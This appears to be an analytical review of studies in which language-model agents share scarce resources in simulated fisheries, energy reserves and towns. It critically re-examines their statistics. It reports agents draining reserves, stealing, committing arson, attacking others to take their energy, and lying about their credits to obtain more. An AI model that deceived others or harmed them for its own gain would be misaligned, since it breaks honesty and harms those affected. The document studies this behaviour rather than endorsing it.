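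The ratio, ρ, doesn't by itself show how large a shock the population can absorb. In the doubling lake, the maximum renewal is K/2, so the threshold 2D equals ρK. In the logistic lake, the maximum is rK/4, and the earlier formula for the lower equilibrium becomes (K/2)(1 − √(1 − ρ)). The table gives both thresholds as shares of capacity.

| Need divided by maximum renewal (ρ) | Threshold in the doubling lake | Threshold in the logistic lake |
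|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 15% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 23% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 34% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 50% |

At a ratio of 0.7, if a disease killed half the fish and the agents kept taking the same catch, the doubling lake would eventually collapse, while the logistic lake would recover.

### An energy reserve that could have lasted

Rehm changed the lake's capacity over time. *Draining the Energy Commons* (July 2026) instead changed the renewal rate and kept demand constant, which makes it possible to locate the point at which agents begin to overuse a resource.

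Four agents each have 7.25 kWh of surplus electricity by day and need 10 kWh at night. That leaves the group 11 kWh short per round. A shared reserve holds up to 60 kWh, starts at 30 and renews logistically. During the day, agents can store their surplus in a private battery or add some of it to the reserve. At night, they can switch off flexible demand. They then use their batteries and request the rest from the reserve. If the reserve runs short, the utility grid covers the remainder at a high cost.

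Each agent's goal in the prompt was to maintain its own electricity service for as long as the run lasted. Agents knew from the prompt that the reserve was finite and that heavy use could reduce its future capacity, but they had no instructions to protect it or cooperate. They couldn't communicate, had no record of each other's contributions or withdrawals, and didn't know that a run had 24 rounds.

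The researchers tested three model families, with four copies of one model in each run. They ran each family ten times in each of six conditions, for 180 runs in total. Four conditions set ρ at 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. The other two kept ρ at 1.2, but one gave the agents more reasoning effort and the other made the reserve renew faster.

Their main measure is the reserve gap:

G = (1/T) · Σₜ max(0, Mₜ − Sₜ)/Mₜ.

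Here T is the number of rounds, Sₜ is the energy left at the end of night t, and Mₜ is half the reserve's current capacity, the level at which it renews fastest. A night counts as 0 if the reserve ends at or above Mₜ and as 1 if it ends empty. If the reserve stays at 30 kWh for half the run and is empty for the other half, the gap is 0.5. The table gives the mean gap for each condition.

| Model | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 1.0 | ρ = 1.1 | ρ = 1.2 | ρ = 1.2, more reasoning | ρ = 1.2, faster renewal |
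|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 0 | 0.132 | 0.394 | 0.463 | 0.630 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0 | 0.005 | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.102 | 0.630 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.355 | 0.576 | 0.581 | 0.717 |

The gap stays at or near zero as long as renewal can match demand, so the prompt alone doesn't make agents drain the reserve. Within each family, all ten runs at a ratio of 1.1 had a larger gap than any of the ten at 1.0. If the ratio made no difference, the chance of this split in any one family would be 1 in 184,756.

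At 1.2, with the usual reasoning effort and renewal rate, 29 of 30 runs ended at least one night with an effectively empty reserve. The average round in which this first happened ranged from 14 for Grok to 20 for GPT. An empty reserve can't renew itself, but agents can refill it from their daytime surplus. None of the groups restored it before the run ended. The agents' policy prevented recovery, as in the lake whose fleet catches every arriving fish.

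Empty reserves hurt the agents that had drained them. At a ratio of 1.2, between 93% and 99% of all fallback energy fell in the second half of the run. The reserve also lost 4.9 to 7.2 kWh of its capacity, compared with 1.5 to 2.7 kWh at a ratio of 1.0. These losses are measured at the end of the run and are not necessarily permanent, because the reserve's condition can improve again. A damaged reserve can also score better on the reserve gap with the same amount of energy in it, because 25 kWh counts as too low when capacity is 60 kWh but not when it has dropped to 50 kWh.

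### How little restraint was missing

At a ratio of 1.2, the reserve could renew at most 9.17 kWh per round, while the agents were 11 kWh short. Cutting demand by 1.83 kWh per night would have closed the gap at the start. That is less than half a kWh per agent, or about 5% of each agent's nightly demand. The required cut would be slightly larger once the reserve began to wear.

The agents showed some restraint, or at least had other energy to draw on. If they had taken the full 11 kWh from the reserve every night, it would have run out in round 10 even without wear, according to the renewal formula. The reserve lasted four to ten rounds longer, which charged batteries may partly explain.

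The agents seem to have cut demand far more once the reserve was gone. With the reserve empty, the group was 11 kWh short every night, but the reported fallback works out at only about 3 to 5 kWh per night from then on. Unless charge left in the batteries covered the rest, the agents must have switched off about 6 to 8 kWh of demand. They could apparently make cuts several times larger than the one that would have preserved the reserve, but they made them too late.

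To test more formally whether depletion was avoidable, the researchers computed a planner benchmark. The planner picks one fixed set of fractions for contributing, cutting demand and requesting energy, and applies it to all four agents in every round. It minimises the group's losses over time, counting a kWh of fallback as twice as bad as a kWh of switched-off demand. The planner's reserve gap was zero at every ratio, which shows that the reserve could have lasted even under a policy that can't respond to the reserve's current level.

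In a second benchmark, each agent minimises only its own losses, and the result depends on how heavily it weights later rounds. If each round counts 95% as much as the one before, a loss ten rounds away counts about 60% as much as one today, and selfish agents keep the gap at zero. If each round counts only 90% as much, a loss ten rounds away counts about 35% as much, and the gap rises to 0.356 at a ratio of 1.1 and 0.582 at 1.2. The language models' gaps match those of selfish optimisers that weight each round at about 90% to 92% of the one before.

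The comparison with impatient optimisers is less certain than the planner result. The search for selfish policies stopped once no agent could improve its outcome by more than about 5%, so some incentive to take more may remain. The benchmark also assumes an endless future, while the runs lasted 24 rounds. The match with impatient optimisers doesn't show that the models discount the future. *Draining the Energy Commons* notes that poor planning, a partial understanding of renewal or failed coordination could produce the same decline.

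More reasoning didn't reliably lead agents to leave more of the resource for later. It reduced Gemini's gap from 0.455 to 0.102 but made no clear difference for GPT or Grok, and in all three families the average reserve still dropped below the level at which the resource renews fastest.

Faster renewal didn't help either, because the researchers raised demand to 16.2 kWh to keep the ratio at 1.2. The gaps grew in every family. One reason may be that the shortage rose from 1.83 to 2.7 kWh per round, while the reserve that had to cover it stayed the same size. With full withdrawals and no wear, the reserve would run dry in round 7 instead of round 10. Agents in two worlds with the same ratio can therefore have different amounts of time to react.

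### Raising the cost of staying alive

A designer can also create scarcity by making each agent use more food. In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, Pasichnyk (2026) placed 16 Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents on a 9-by-9 grid, where they could gather, move, trade, attack, rest or train. Each agent consumed food every turn and died when it had none left. Under the Yerkes-Dodson law in psychology, performance is best at moderate stress, and Pasichnyk expected cooperation to follow the same pattern.

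The main experiment kept the food supply constant at eight sites that each produced three units per turn. A run ended after 60 turns or when only one agent was left. The last column of the table shows the 24 units of new food per turn divided by the upkeep, with the result rounded down.

| Upkeep | Trades | Attacks | Survivors | Turns | Agents that new food could support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
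| 2 (first run) | 11 | 76 | 3 | 60 | 12 |
| 2 (second run) | 12 | 85 | 4 | 60 | 12 |
| 4 | 12 | 63 | 2 | 60 | 6 |
| 5 | 29 | 61 | 2 | 60 | 4 |
| 6 | 16 | 39 | 1 | 58 | 4 |
| 7 | 8 | 19 | 1 | 20 | 3 |

Trades peaked at 29 when upkeep was 5. Pasichnyk argues that agents at this level were hungry enough to need each other but lived long enough to cooperate. However, the peak comes from a single run, as does the result for every other upkeep level except 2.

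The decline in trading at an upkeep of 7 also depends on how one counts trades. That run lasted a third as long as the one at 5. Agents made 0.40 trades per turn at 7 and 0.48 at 5, which is a small difference between single runs, and fewer agents were alive to trade at 7. Trading also made up a larger share of all actions at 7 than at any other level. The table is stronger evidence that high upkeep kills agents quickly than that it stops surviving agents from cooperating.

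In the long run, none of these worlds produced enough food for all 16 agents. Even at an upkeep of 2, the new food could support only 12. But the agents also started with reserves, which Pasichnyk reports would last about 12 turns at an upkeep of 5. That implies roughly 60 units each. Together with the new food, this comes to about 2,400 units over 60 turns, while 16 agents at an upkeep of 2 need 1,920. At that upkeep everyone could in principle have survived, yet at most four did. Some food was probably out of reach or went uncollected, and the agents attacked each other about 80 times per run. Those deaths look more like a failure of restraint or coordination than an unavoidable collapse. At an upkeep of 4, 16 agents would need 3,840 units, so some would have had to die.

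Pasichnyk also reports that in an earlier set of runs, with upkeep between 8 and 15, extreme pressure ended runs within 5 to 12 turns and left agents doing little except moving. The number of food sites also varied, so upkeep may not be the only cause. The run with the highest upkeep, 15, lasted five turns and had no trades.

Another run kept upkeep at 2 and let agents reproduce with a partner. No agent attacked in 40 turns, and 12 of the 19 agents that ever lived were still alive at the end. The run also changed the grid, the number of turns and the available actions, so it can't show that reproduction made the agents peaceful.

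### Sharing and killing as food runs out

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) tested several models in a grid world, both with plentiful energy and with none. The prompt describes only the agents' surroundings and possible actions, and states no goal.

When energy was plentiful and sharing and attacks were switched off, agents running on GPT-4o-mini reproduced without being told to. Their population grew exponentially for 200 steps, and few of them died. Most had a child soon after they had enough energy, while some saved up more first. The researchers used only this model because unlimited growth made the runs too expensive. They therefore didn't see whether the agents would have slowed their reproduction in time, or what happens when such a population outgrows its food.

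In a second experiment, the researchers allowed sharing and attacks but capped the population at 60 agents by blocking further births. Over 1,000 steps, GPT-4o agents shared often and attacked occasionally. Gemini 2.5 Flash agents tended to share less when they attacked more. GPT-4.1-mini agents often tried to reproduce, rarely shared, and didn't attack. The cap kept the population from growing until it ran out of food, so this experiment tests how agents behave in a crowd more than whether they can avoid collapse.

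The researchers then removed all food and placed two agents next to each other with 20 units of energy each. If they stand still, both can live for 20 steps, or one can live for up to about 40 if it immediately takes the other's energy. Sharing can't keep both alive for longer than 20 steps. Without outside help, the agents can affect when they die out but can't prevent it.

The reported percentages correspond to six trials per model. The table gives the number of trials with an attack or a gift of energy, first under the standard prompt and then under a prompt that presented the situation as a game.

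| Model | Attacks | Sharing | Attacks, "game" prompt | Sharing, "game" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 of 6 | 0 | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 of 6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 of 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 1 of 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 5 of 6 | 0 | 6 of 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 of 6 | 0 | 3 of 6 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 of 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

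The researchers interpret the attacks as a survival instinct that models acquire from their training data, and say that aggression appeared only in larger models. The second claim needs qualifying, because neither GPT-4.1 nor Claude Sonnet 4 attacked in any trial. The attack rates are also uncertain because there were only six trials. GPT-4o attacked in five of the six, which is compatible with a true rate from about 36% to almost 100%.

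A fixed instinct is a less convincing explanation for the attacks because the word "game" changed how often GPT-4o attacked. Its attacks fell from five trials to one, although the energy, the distance between the agents and the certainty of death were the same. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked equally often under both prompts. To measure how agents respond to scarcity, an experimenter should therefore test each level of scarcity with several descriptions of the same world.

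## Choosing the agents: models, values and mixtures

Presenting the starvation test as a game changed how often GPT-4o attacked, but replacing the model or telling it to hold different values could change much more. Two studies from 2026 kept the simulated world the same and varied the agents. Akkil and colleagues ran Emergence World with agents built on models from four companies. In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues mostly used one model and switched ten human values on or off through prompts.

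### One town, five populations

Emergence World is a town with more than 40 places, live news and New York's weather. Its ten agents have roles such as scientist, explorer and conflict mediator, and more than 120 tools, including voting, blogging and arson. Agents constantly lose energy and have to go home and pay credits to recharge. Each agent starts with three credits and can earn more by presenting its work to the others, who vote on grants. It can also ask for credits or steal up to ten at a time. New laws and new agents both need 70% approval.

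Akkil and colleagues ran this town for 15 days with each of five populations. In four of them, all ten agents used the same model. In the fifth, three agents ran on Gemini, three on Grok, two on Claude and two on GPT-5-mini. The crime totals in the table come from their company's announcement and count every successful punch, theft or arson.

| Agents | Alive at the end | Crimes | New articles in the constitution |
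|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 12 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 15 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (within seven days) | 2 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (about four days) | 183 | 0 |

Each row describes a single run. Akkil and colleagues repeated every condition several times and report that the broad outcome was the same each time, but they don't say how many repeats there were or how many agents survived in each. So the table shows what can happen in these populations, but doesn't give reliable rates.

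The results aren't a ranking of the four companies either. Akkil and colleagues chose models for their low cost, and used a version of Grok that answers without a reasoning phase. The prompt also tells each agent which model it runs on, so an agent could imitate descriptions of that model in its training data. A test with the name removed would check for this.

Akkil and colleagues classify the worlds with a rubric that defines collapse as fewer than half of the starting agents still operating. Three of the five worlds meet that criterion, but they apply the label only to the Grok world. They label the mixed world "complexity" and the GPT-5-mini world "dysfunction", a category that the rubric limits to intact populations.

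### Dying with and without violence

The two extinct populations behaved very differently. The Grok agents began fighting within hours, and five of them had broken the rules by the end of the first day. The GPT-5-mini agents hardly fought at all, but they also did little to stay alive, even though the prompt warned every agent in capital letters that it would die at zero energy. They cast no votes, and Gizmodo reports that they made only two proposals. Only 23.5% of the town's buildings were visited by at least three of the ten agents, compared with 88.2% in the Claude world.

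It is tempting to conclude that violence killed one population and inactivity the other. But the Gemini agents were about as violent as the Grok agents, and none of them died. Both populations committed about 4.6 crimes per agent per day, assuming that the Grok agents all lived for about four days. (If some died sooner, their rate was higher.)

Akkil and colleagues also had a language model flag possible violations in the logs, including failed attempts and mere mentions of a crime. The timing of these flags differed between the two worlds. Over the first four dates, the model flagged 315 actions in the Grok world and 131 in the Gemini world. The highest daily count in the Grok world was 100, and the Gemini world exceeded that on four later dates without losing any agents.

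Agents in this town die only when they run out of energy or when the others vote to remove them, so punches can't kill them. Crime can still kill indirectly. A robbed agent may be unable to pay for a recharge, and arson closes a building for four hours, so burning an agent's home could keep it from recharging.

At least one Grok agent in the violent world neglected the action that would have kept it alive, as the GPT-5-mini agents did, and other Grok agents may have done the same. The agent, named Mira, told others that it was dying and needed one credit, while it held about 15 and did not recharge. Akkil and colleagues list this as a case of deception. To find out how much the fighting contributed to the deaths, a researcher would need each agent's energy, credits and access to its home shortly before it died.

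The speed of the extinction points to a shared cause. If each agent dies with probability m per day, independently of the others, then all ten are dead after four days with probability

(1 − (1 − m)⁴)¹⁰.

This reaches one half when m is about 0.49. For an even chance of losing all ten agents within seven days, as happened in the GPT-5-mini world, m has to be about 0.32. Yet the Claude and Gemini agents lived through a combined 300 agent-days in the same town without a death, so ten unrelated accidents are a poor explanation. Even if every Grok agent did face a 49% risk of death each day, something common to all of them must have made the risk that high.

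That common cause could be neglect rather than a chain of attacks. All ten agents started with the same resources, lost energy at the same constant rate and ran on the same model, so if they all neglected to recharge, they would die at about the same time even if they never met. An experimenter could distinguish between these explanations by giving the agents different amounts of starting energy. Neglect would be the more likely cause if they then died in order of starting energy, and their influence on one another would be if they still died together.

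### A population that could only shrink

No vote ever added an agent, so a final count of ten means that none died in the 15 days. It doesn't show that the population could replace its losses.

The mixed world came closest to replacing a lost agent. Its agents proposed a newcomer named Lux, and the Town Hall marked the proposal as implemented. They wrote a protocol for welcoming Lux and published a letter to it, signed by both Claude agents. But Lux never appeared on the list of residents. Akkil and colleagues count Lux as a made-up agent in their audit of false statements, although the official record listed it as approved by the town. The program that administers the Town Hall is a language model, so the town's software, rather than the agents' choices, may have kept this population from growing. Before treating a decline as irreversible, a designer should test that every action that could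 rescue the population works.

The voting threshold also becomes harder to meet as a population shrinks. Among ten agents, seven votes are enough. If only living agents count, three survivors have to be unanimous, because two out of three is 67%, which is too low. One uncooperative survivor can then block every replacement.

Agents can also shrink the population by voting to remove members. In one case, an agent named Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal. Deaths from lack of energy and removals by vote both lower the count of survivors, though some agents might consider the removals just. Reporting the two separately would show whether the population shrank because its institutions failed or because they removed members.

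### What mixing the models changed

An agent's survival did not depend only on its model. If it had, the five mixed-world agents that ran on Claude or Gemini would have lived and the other five would have died. Only three agents survived, so at least two died even though their models had lost no agents in their own worlds.

Akkil and colleagues suggest that mixing models may partly prevent runaway escalation. The survivor counts support a narrower claim, that mixing may reduce the chance of losing every agent without improving average survival. A builder who picked one of the four models at random for all ten agents would end up with either ten survivors or none, five on average. The mixed world had fewer than five survivors but avoided extinction. With only one reported mixed run, however, nobody can say how dependable this protection is.

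Agents in the mixed world voluntarily transferred 4.4 credits per agent per day, more than five times as many as the Claude agents did in their own world, so scarce credits alone don't explain the deaths. Either the credits didn't reach the agents that needed them, or those agents received them and didn't recharge in time.

The agents' behaviour also changed. The table gives the share of each model's actions that broke a rule.

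| Model | In its own world | In the mixed world |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude | 0% | 0.04% |

Akkil and colleagues attribute these changes to "normative drift", meaning that an agent's conduct depends partly on the norms of the agents around it. On this account, living in a mostly peaceful population restrained the Grok agents, while a violent minority made the Claude agents behave worse.

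The fall in the Grok rate is large, but restraint is only one possible reason. The three Grok agents in the mixed world were a scientist, a capability architect and an intelligence specialist, while the 4.6% rate is an average over all ten roles. Agents running the same model can also differ greatly. Among the three Gemini agents in the mixed world, Flora broke a rule in 7.8% of its actions and Anchor in 0.6%. A fairer comparison would match each Grok agent in the mixed world with the one that had the same role in the other world.

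Retaliation could also produce a tenfold difference without any change in norms. In the Grok world, one agent punched another and was hit back within the same minute. Akkil told Shaastra, a magazine from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, that both hugs and crimes spread from agent to agent. Suppose each violation provokes m further ones on average. An unprovoked violation then leads to a total of

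1 + m + m² + … = 1/(1 − m)

violations. If m is 0.9 among Grok agents and close to zero among calmer neighbours, the same number of unprovoked attacks leads to ten times as many violations in the Grok world. An experimenter could test this by counting separately the violations that follow an attack on the offender and those that don't.

The evidence that Claude agents learned bad behaviour is much weaker. They committed three violations in 8,168 actions, all by one agent, Kade. After Flora had burned down Kade's home twice and the shared library twice, Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. Nobody committed arson in the Claude world, so Kade never faced this situation there. The episode shows that a Claude agent may retaliate when another agent attacks it, but Kade might have done the same on the first day, before it could have learned the behaviour.

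The difference between Kade's records in the two worlds could also be due to chance. Kade committed three violations in 4,122 actions in the mixed world and none in 1,826 actions in the Claude world. At its mixed-world rate, it would have averaged 1.3 violations in the Claude world, with about a one-in-four chance of committing none. The nine other Claude agents also had clean records in that world, which makes the contrast somewhat stronger. But Kade's three violations were all part of one quarrel, so they count as little more than a single event.

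### Two totals for the same world

How peaceful the mixed world was depends on which total is right. The company's announcement gives 352 crimes, but the paper's agent-by-agent table adds up to 237 violations. The paper's total should if anything be higher than the company's, because it includes Kade's threat, which isn't on the list of crimes. The paper also gives two figures for Flora's arsons, 28 in the table and 56 in an appendix.

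If each model had kept the violation rate from its own world, the mixed agents would have committed about 385 violations in the actions they took. A total of 237 would be a substantial improvement on that, but 352 would be a small one. The paper uses the smaller total when it attributes 91% of the violations to Flora and Mira. Anyone who wants to build on these results should first recount the violations from the logs, which Akkil and colleagues say they have released.

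Crime in the mixed world eventually levelled off. The paper suggests that the agents may have begun to restrain themselves, but Akkil and colleagues write in the announcement that the plateau came when seven agents had died. With fewer agents left to commit crimes, the total would have levelled off even if the survivors had behaved as before. The number of crimes per living agent per day would show whether their behaviour changed.

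Press coverage used the company's totals. *AI agents turned to theft, intimidation and collapse in simulated worlds* (Desmarais, 2026) gives 352 crimes for the mixed world, and *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest* (Angelo, 2026) correctly reports 183 for Grok and 683 for Gemini. Neither article mentions that the figures come from one selected run per condition. Neither quotes a researcher from outside the company, and the public interpretation of the experiment has so far come mostly from the people who built it.

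Some summaries made claims that the data don't support. OECD's *Grok AI Causes Total Societal Collapse in Simulation* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, says that Gemini "maintained order". The Gemini agents survived, but they committed more crimes than any other population. Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* reports the researchers' view that the agents turned to crime because they had ample time to develop distinct personalities, but the Grok agents did so within a few hours.

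Which world was safest depends on the measure. The Claude world had no crimes, but it had more verified deception than any other. In 18 cases, an agent claimed to have no credits when its account held some. Claude agents also cast 98% of their votes in favour. They may have agreed with the proposals, or they may have rarely examined them.

Akkil and colleagues expected that early records could predict how a world would end. Crime was a poor predictor of survival, at least in these runs. After seven dates, their automatic classifier had flagged 249 actions in the Gemini world, which kept all its agents, and 127 in the mixed world, which lost seven. Energy levels and recharges would probably predict survival better, since they are much closer to the cause of death.

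Akkil and colleagues note that each company's flagship model might behave differently, and they plan to test more models and population sizes. No results with newer models seem to have appeared by December 2026. The table is therefore weak evidence of what the best models would do in the same town.

### Changing values without changing the model

Replacing one model with another changes the agents' knowledge, habits and attitude to rules all at once. Zhang and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of values. In their simulated town, CIVA, 25 residents running on GPT-4o share three factories. Each day, residents exchange messages and choose where to work. They can also explore, pay to bring a new resident into the town, give resources away, attack someone or propose a merger between factories. They remember only the last three days.

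Each resident needs between 0.9 and 1.1 units of resources a day and starts with 7 to 9. Those who can't pay die. A successful attack also kills its target and hands all the victim's resources to the attacker. If the attacker has x units and the target has y, the attack succeeds with probability

1/(1 + e^−(x − y)).

An attack has a 50% chance of succeeding if both residents have the same amount and an 88% chance if the attacker has two units more. The attacker loses nothing if the attack fails. Under these rules, even rare violence is dangerous. If 5% of residents attacked someone of equal strength each day, the town would lose about half its population in 27 days, unless newcomers replaced the dead.

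Zhang and colleagues took their ten values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. The values include benevolence (caring for people close by), power, security and tradition. For each value, one prompt told the residents to hold it and another told them to reject it. The prompt against benevolence, for instance, told them to act "with indifference toward others' needs". Zhang and colleagues ran each condition three times and compared it with runs that had no value prompt.

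The population quickly collapsed when all residents rejected benevolence or security, and it stayed small when they all valued power or stimulation. Rejecting tradition produced a brief boom, and conformity made almost no difference. A second model, Mistral Medium, showed similar patterns.

These prompts do more than remove a value from an otherwise unchanged agent. On a questionnaire scored from 1 to 6, GPT-4o scored 5.5 for benevolence without any prompt, 5.9 when told to value it and 1.2 when told to reject it. The "with" prompt therefore barely changed the agents, while the "without" prompt reversed their usual benevolence. Zhang and colleagues say they avoided role-playing instructions, but the prompt shared by all residents tells them to stay fully in character. The experiment tests how GPT-4o plays a selfish resident, which may differ from how a model with selfish values would behave.

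### Whether the factories can feed the town

Some of the deaths in CIVA could result from scarcity rather than values. A factory with capacity C and n workers produces

R = C/(1 + e^−0.3(n − 6)),

and its workers share this equally. The three factories have a combined capacity of 25 units, which seems to match 25 residents who need about one unit each. But a factory reaches full capacity only with many workers. If the residents and the capacity are split equally, each factory has 8.3 workers and runs at 67% of capacity. Each worker then gets 0.67 units.

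Mergers solve most of this problem, because the winning factory takes over the other's capacity. The table compares three equal factories with one that has absorbed the others. It also includes towns of 15 residents, which Zhang and colleagues used in a later experiment.

| Residents | Three equal factories, units each | One merged factory, units each |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.67 | 0.997 |
| 15 | 0.71 | 1.56 |

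With three equal factories, 25 residents would run out of savings after about 24 days. Those factories could support only about five residents in the long run. If the residents merged everything on the first day, their income would almost cover the average need, and even those with the greatest need could live on their savings for about 70 days. Since the runs lasted 50 or 100 days, a town of 25 could get through a 50-day run without anyone starving, but only if its residents coordinated early.

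This may help explain why, surprisingly, rejecting power made the town more fragile. Zhang and colleagues observed that these residents cared so much about equality that they had little incentive to expand, and the population kept declining. The wording of the factory prompt may be another reason. It describes funding a merger as the "conquest" of a workplace, so residents who reject domination might refuse the one change that could feed everyone. Renaming the action "cooperative merger" would test this without changing the economics.

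Zhang and colleagues chose the production formula so that workers would have to gather in sufficient numbers without overcrowding a factory. With these settings, adding workers raises total output but lowers each worker's share, so individual workers gain from gathering only through mergers. One worker alone would get 18% of a factory's capacity, six would get 8.3% each and 25 would get 4.0% each.

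### Population area and basin width

To compare whole runs, Zhang and colleagues average the population over time and divide by its starting size. Their measure, the normalised area under the population curve, is

A = (1/T) · Σₜ Nₜ/N₀,

where Nₜ is the population on day t, N₀ is the starting population and T is the number of days. A town that keeps all its residents scores 1, and one that grows can score more.

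The measure is higher for towns whose residents live longer, but it doesn't show whether anyone is left at the end. A town that keeps 24 residents for half the run and then loses them all scores 0.5, as does one that drops from 24 to 12 on the first day and stays there. The first town is extinct, while the second might last indefinitely. Researchers who use this measure should therefore also report the final population.

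The drift function is more informative about recovery. It gives the average change in population for each current size n:

D(n) = E[Nₜ₊₁ − Nₜ | Nₜ = n].

A researcher estimates it by averaging the next-day change in population over all days when the town had about n residents, then fitting a curve through the averages for different values of n. The population holds steady on average where the curve crosses zero, and as in the fishing model, that level can be stable or unstable.

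Zhang and colleagues measured the basin width, which is the distance between the stable population and the unstable one below it. In the fishing example with a harvest of 7.5, the basin width is 75 − 25 = 50 fish. In CIVA, it is the number of residents a town at its stable size can lose before the town tends to keep shrinking. To find this number, they started towns with between 3 and 33 residents and gave the value prompt to half the residents.

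| Condition | Basin width, in residents |
|---|---|
| No value prompt | 19.0 |
| Half reject benevolence | 5.4 |
| Half reject power | 11.2 |
| Half reject tradition | 21.4 |

Without a value prompt, a town at its stable size could therefore lose 19 residents and still tend to recover, but it could lose only about five if half its residents rejected benevolence. Zhang and colleagues call this width the distance to a fold bifurcation (the point where the two equilibria meet and vanish), but it measures how many residents the town can safely lose. The margin in the underlying conditions, meaning how far they can worsen before the equilibria vanish, can shrink much faster. In the fishing model, the width is proportional to the square root of the unused share of the maximum harvest. If CIVA followed the same rule, cutting the width from 19.0 to 5.4 would leave (5.4/19.0)² ≈ 8% of the original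 margin.

Towns below the threshold may shrink because of attacks, or because too few residents have enough savings to bring in newcomers. The factories don't cause the shrinking, since smaller groups of workers earn more per person for a given capacity. The threshold could also arise because the curve pools different towns. A town that starts with six residents has fresh savings, while one that has fallen to six may have none left, or may have inherited a fully merged factory. The drift function depends only on headcount, so it is the same for both. Starting several towns with six residents but different savings and factories would test whether headcount alone predicts recovery.

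Zhang and colleagues also looked for critical slowing down. The correlation between deviations from the average population on successive days was 0.985 without a value prompt, 0.993 when half the residents rejected benevolence, and 0.958 when half rejected tradition. The order of these correlations is consistent with the basin widths, but the values are suspiciously high. A correlation of 0.993 implies that half of a disturbance remains after 99 days, which is about as long as the longest runs. Many towns started far from their stable size, and their slow drift towards it could produce such correlations even if they recover quickly from shocks. Testing only towns that have already reached their stable size would avoid this problem.

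### When only some residents hold a value

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a mixed town becomes gradually more fragile as the share of selfish residents grows, or fails suddenly beyond some share. They gave the value prompts to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of residents in towns of 15, and ran each setting three times.

They report sharp changes at intermediate shares, but are inconsistent about where these occur. In the main text, they put the change for rejecting benevolence at about 25% and the change for valuing power at about 75%. In the appendix, they put the benevolence change at about 50% and report that the area for power was already close to zero at 50%. Their example of a sudden change there is at a different share again, with the area nearly doubling when the share of residents told to value benevolence rose from 75% to 100%.

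Three runs at each of five widely spaced shares can't locate a threshold precisely. The number of residents who receive the prompt may also vary between runs, because Zhang and colleagues define the share as the probability that any one resident gets it. If they drew residents at random, a setting of 25% would typically give the prompt to two to five of the 15. Assigning an exact number would remove this variation, and testing every number from zero to 15 would show whether there is a threshold.

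A threshold from these towns may not apply to larger ones. With the same factories, 15 residents can earn up to 1.56 units each, far more than they need, while 25 can barely cover their needs. The smaller town can therefore absorb some waste or failed coordination that would starve the larger one. Zhang and colleagues also ran a test with 100 residents and a capacity of 100, which restores the original ratio of one unit per resident. Towns that valued benevolence again grew, and towns that rejected it declined. But every resident in this test received the same prompt, so it doesn't show how many selfish residents a large town could tolerate.

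## Letting agents make their own rules before resources run out

A population whose habits would ruin it may still survive if its members agree on better rules in time. In most of the worlds described so far, the designer wrote the rules and the agents could only choose how to behave under them. In Rehm's fishery, GovSim-SelfGovern, the agents also write laws as short Python programs, vote on them and then live under them.

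The fishery is the doubling lake described earlier. Each of the five agents needs 7 units per round and starves if its catch and savings fall short. All five run on the same model, and a run lasts at most 12 rounds.

After fishing, the agents talk, and each may propose a law. A law can change catch limits, penalties, savings accounts, a shared treasury or the membership of the group. A program first runs the law on a copy of the world. If the law fails this test, for example because it creates fish from nothing, the agent that proposed it sees the error and gets up to two chances to fix it. The agents then vote using a ballot that gives a one-sentence summary of the law and lists what it would change if it ran at that moment. A law that wins a majority runs in every later round unless the agents repeal it.

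Rehm counts a run as a success if

m = 12 and R = 0,

where m is the number of completed rounds and R is the number of agents that starved. Exile doesn't count as starvation, so a community that votes out four of its five members and keeps the last one fed until round 12 is a success. The score therefore needs a count of survivors beside it.

### Where self-rule helped

The experiment used the three lakes described earlier, with final capacities of 100, 65 and 56. The two smaller lakes also started at 100 and shrank by up to 15 per round. Only the lake that stayed at 100 could keep replacing the 35 units that five agents needed each round. For each lake, Rehm ran each of eight models five times with laws and five times without. Agents without laws could still talk to each other.

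| Final capacity | Success without laws | Success with laws | Mean rounds without laws | Mean rounds with laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (abundance) | 52.5% | 75.0% | 10.0 | 11.1 |
| 65 (moderate scarcity) | 5.0% | 5.0% | 7.4 | 8.6 |
| 56 (fatal scarcity) | 0% | 2.5% | 7.5 | 8.1 |

The improvement under abundance may be due to chance. Rehm paired each run with laws with a lawless run of the same model and random seed. In 15 pairs only one run succeeded, and in 12 of those it was the one with laws. If laws made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur with probability .035. But this was one of six such tests, and correcting for that raises the figure to .211.

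Much of the gain also comes from one model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Without laws, it emptied the abundant lake after 2.6 rounds on average and never succeeded, but with laws it succeeded in four of five runs. The other seven models' combined success rate rose from 60% to 74%.

Mistral Large 3 had a problem that catch limits, the most common kind of law, can't fix. In the abundant lake, its groups without laws lasted all 12 rounds every time and never took more than the lake could replace, but on average only 1.6 of the five agents survived. The others starved even though the lake could have fed them all. Letting agents make their own laws never led to success with this model either.

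Under moderate scarcity, groups with laws lasted about one round longer but succeeded no more often. The agents needed to save some of the early surplus for the leaner rounds, and few groups did.

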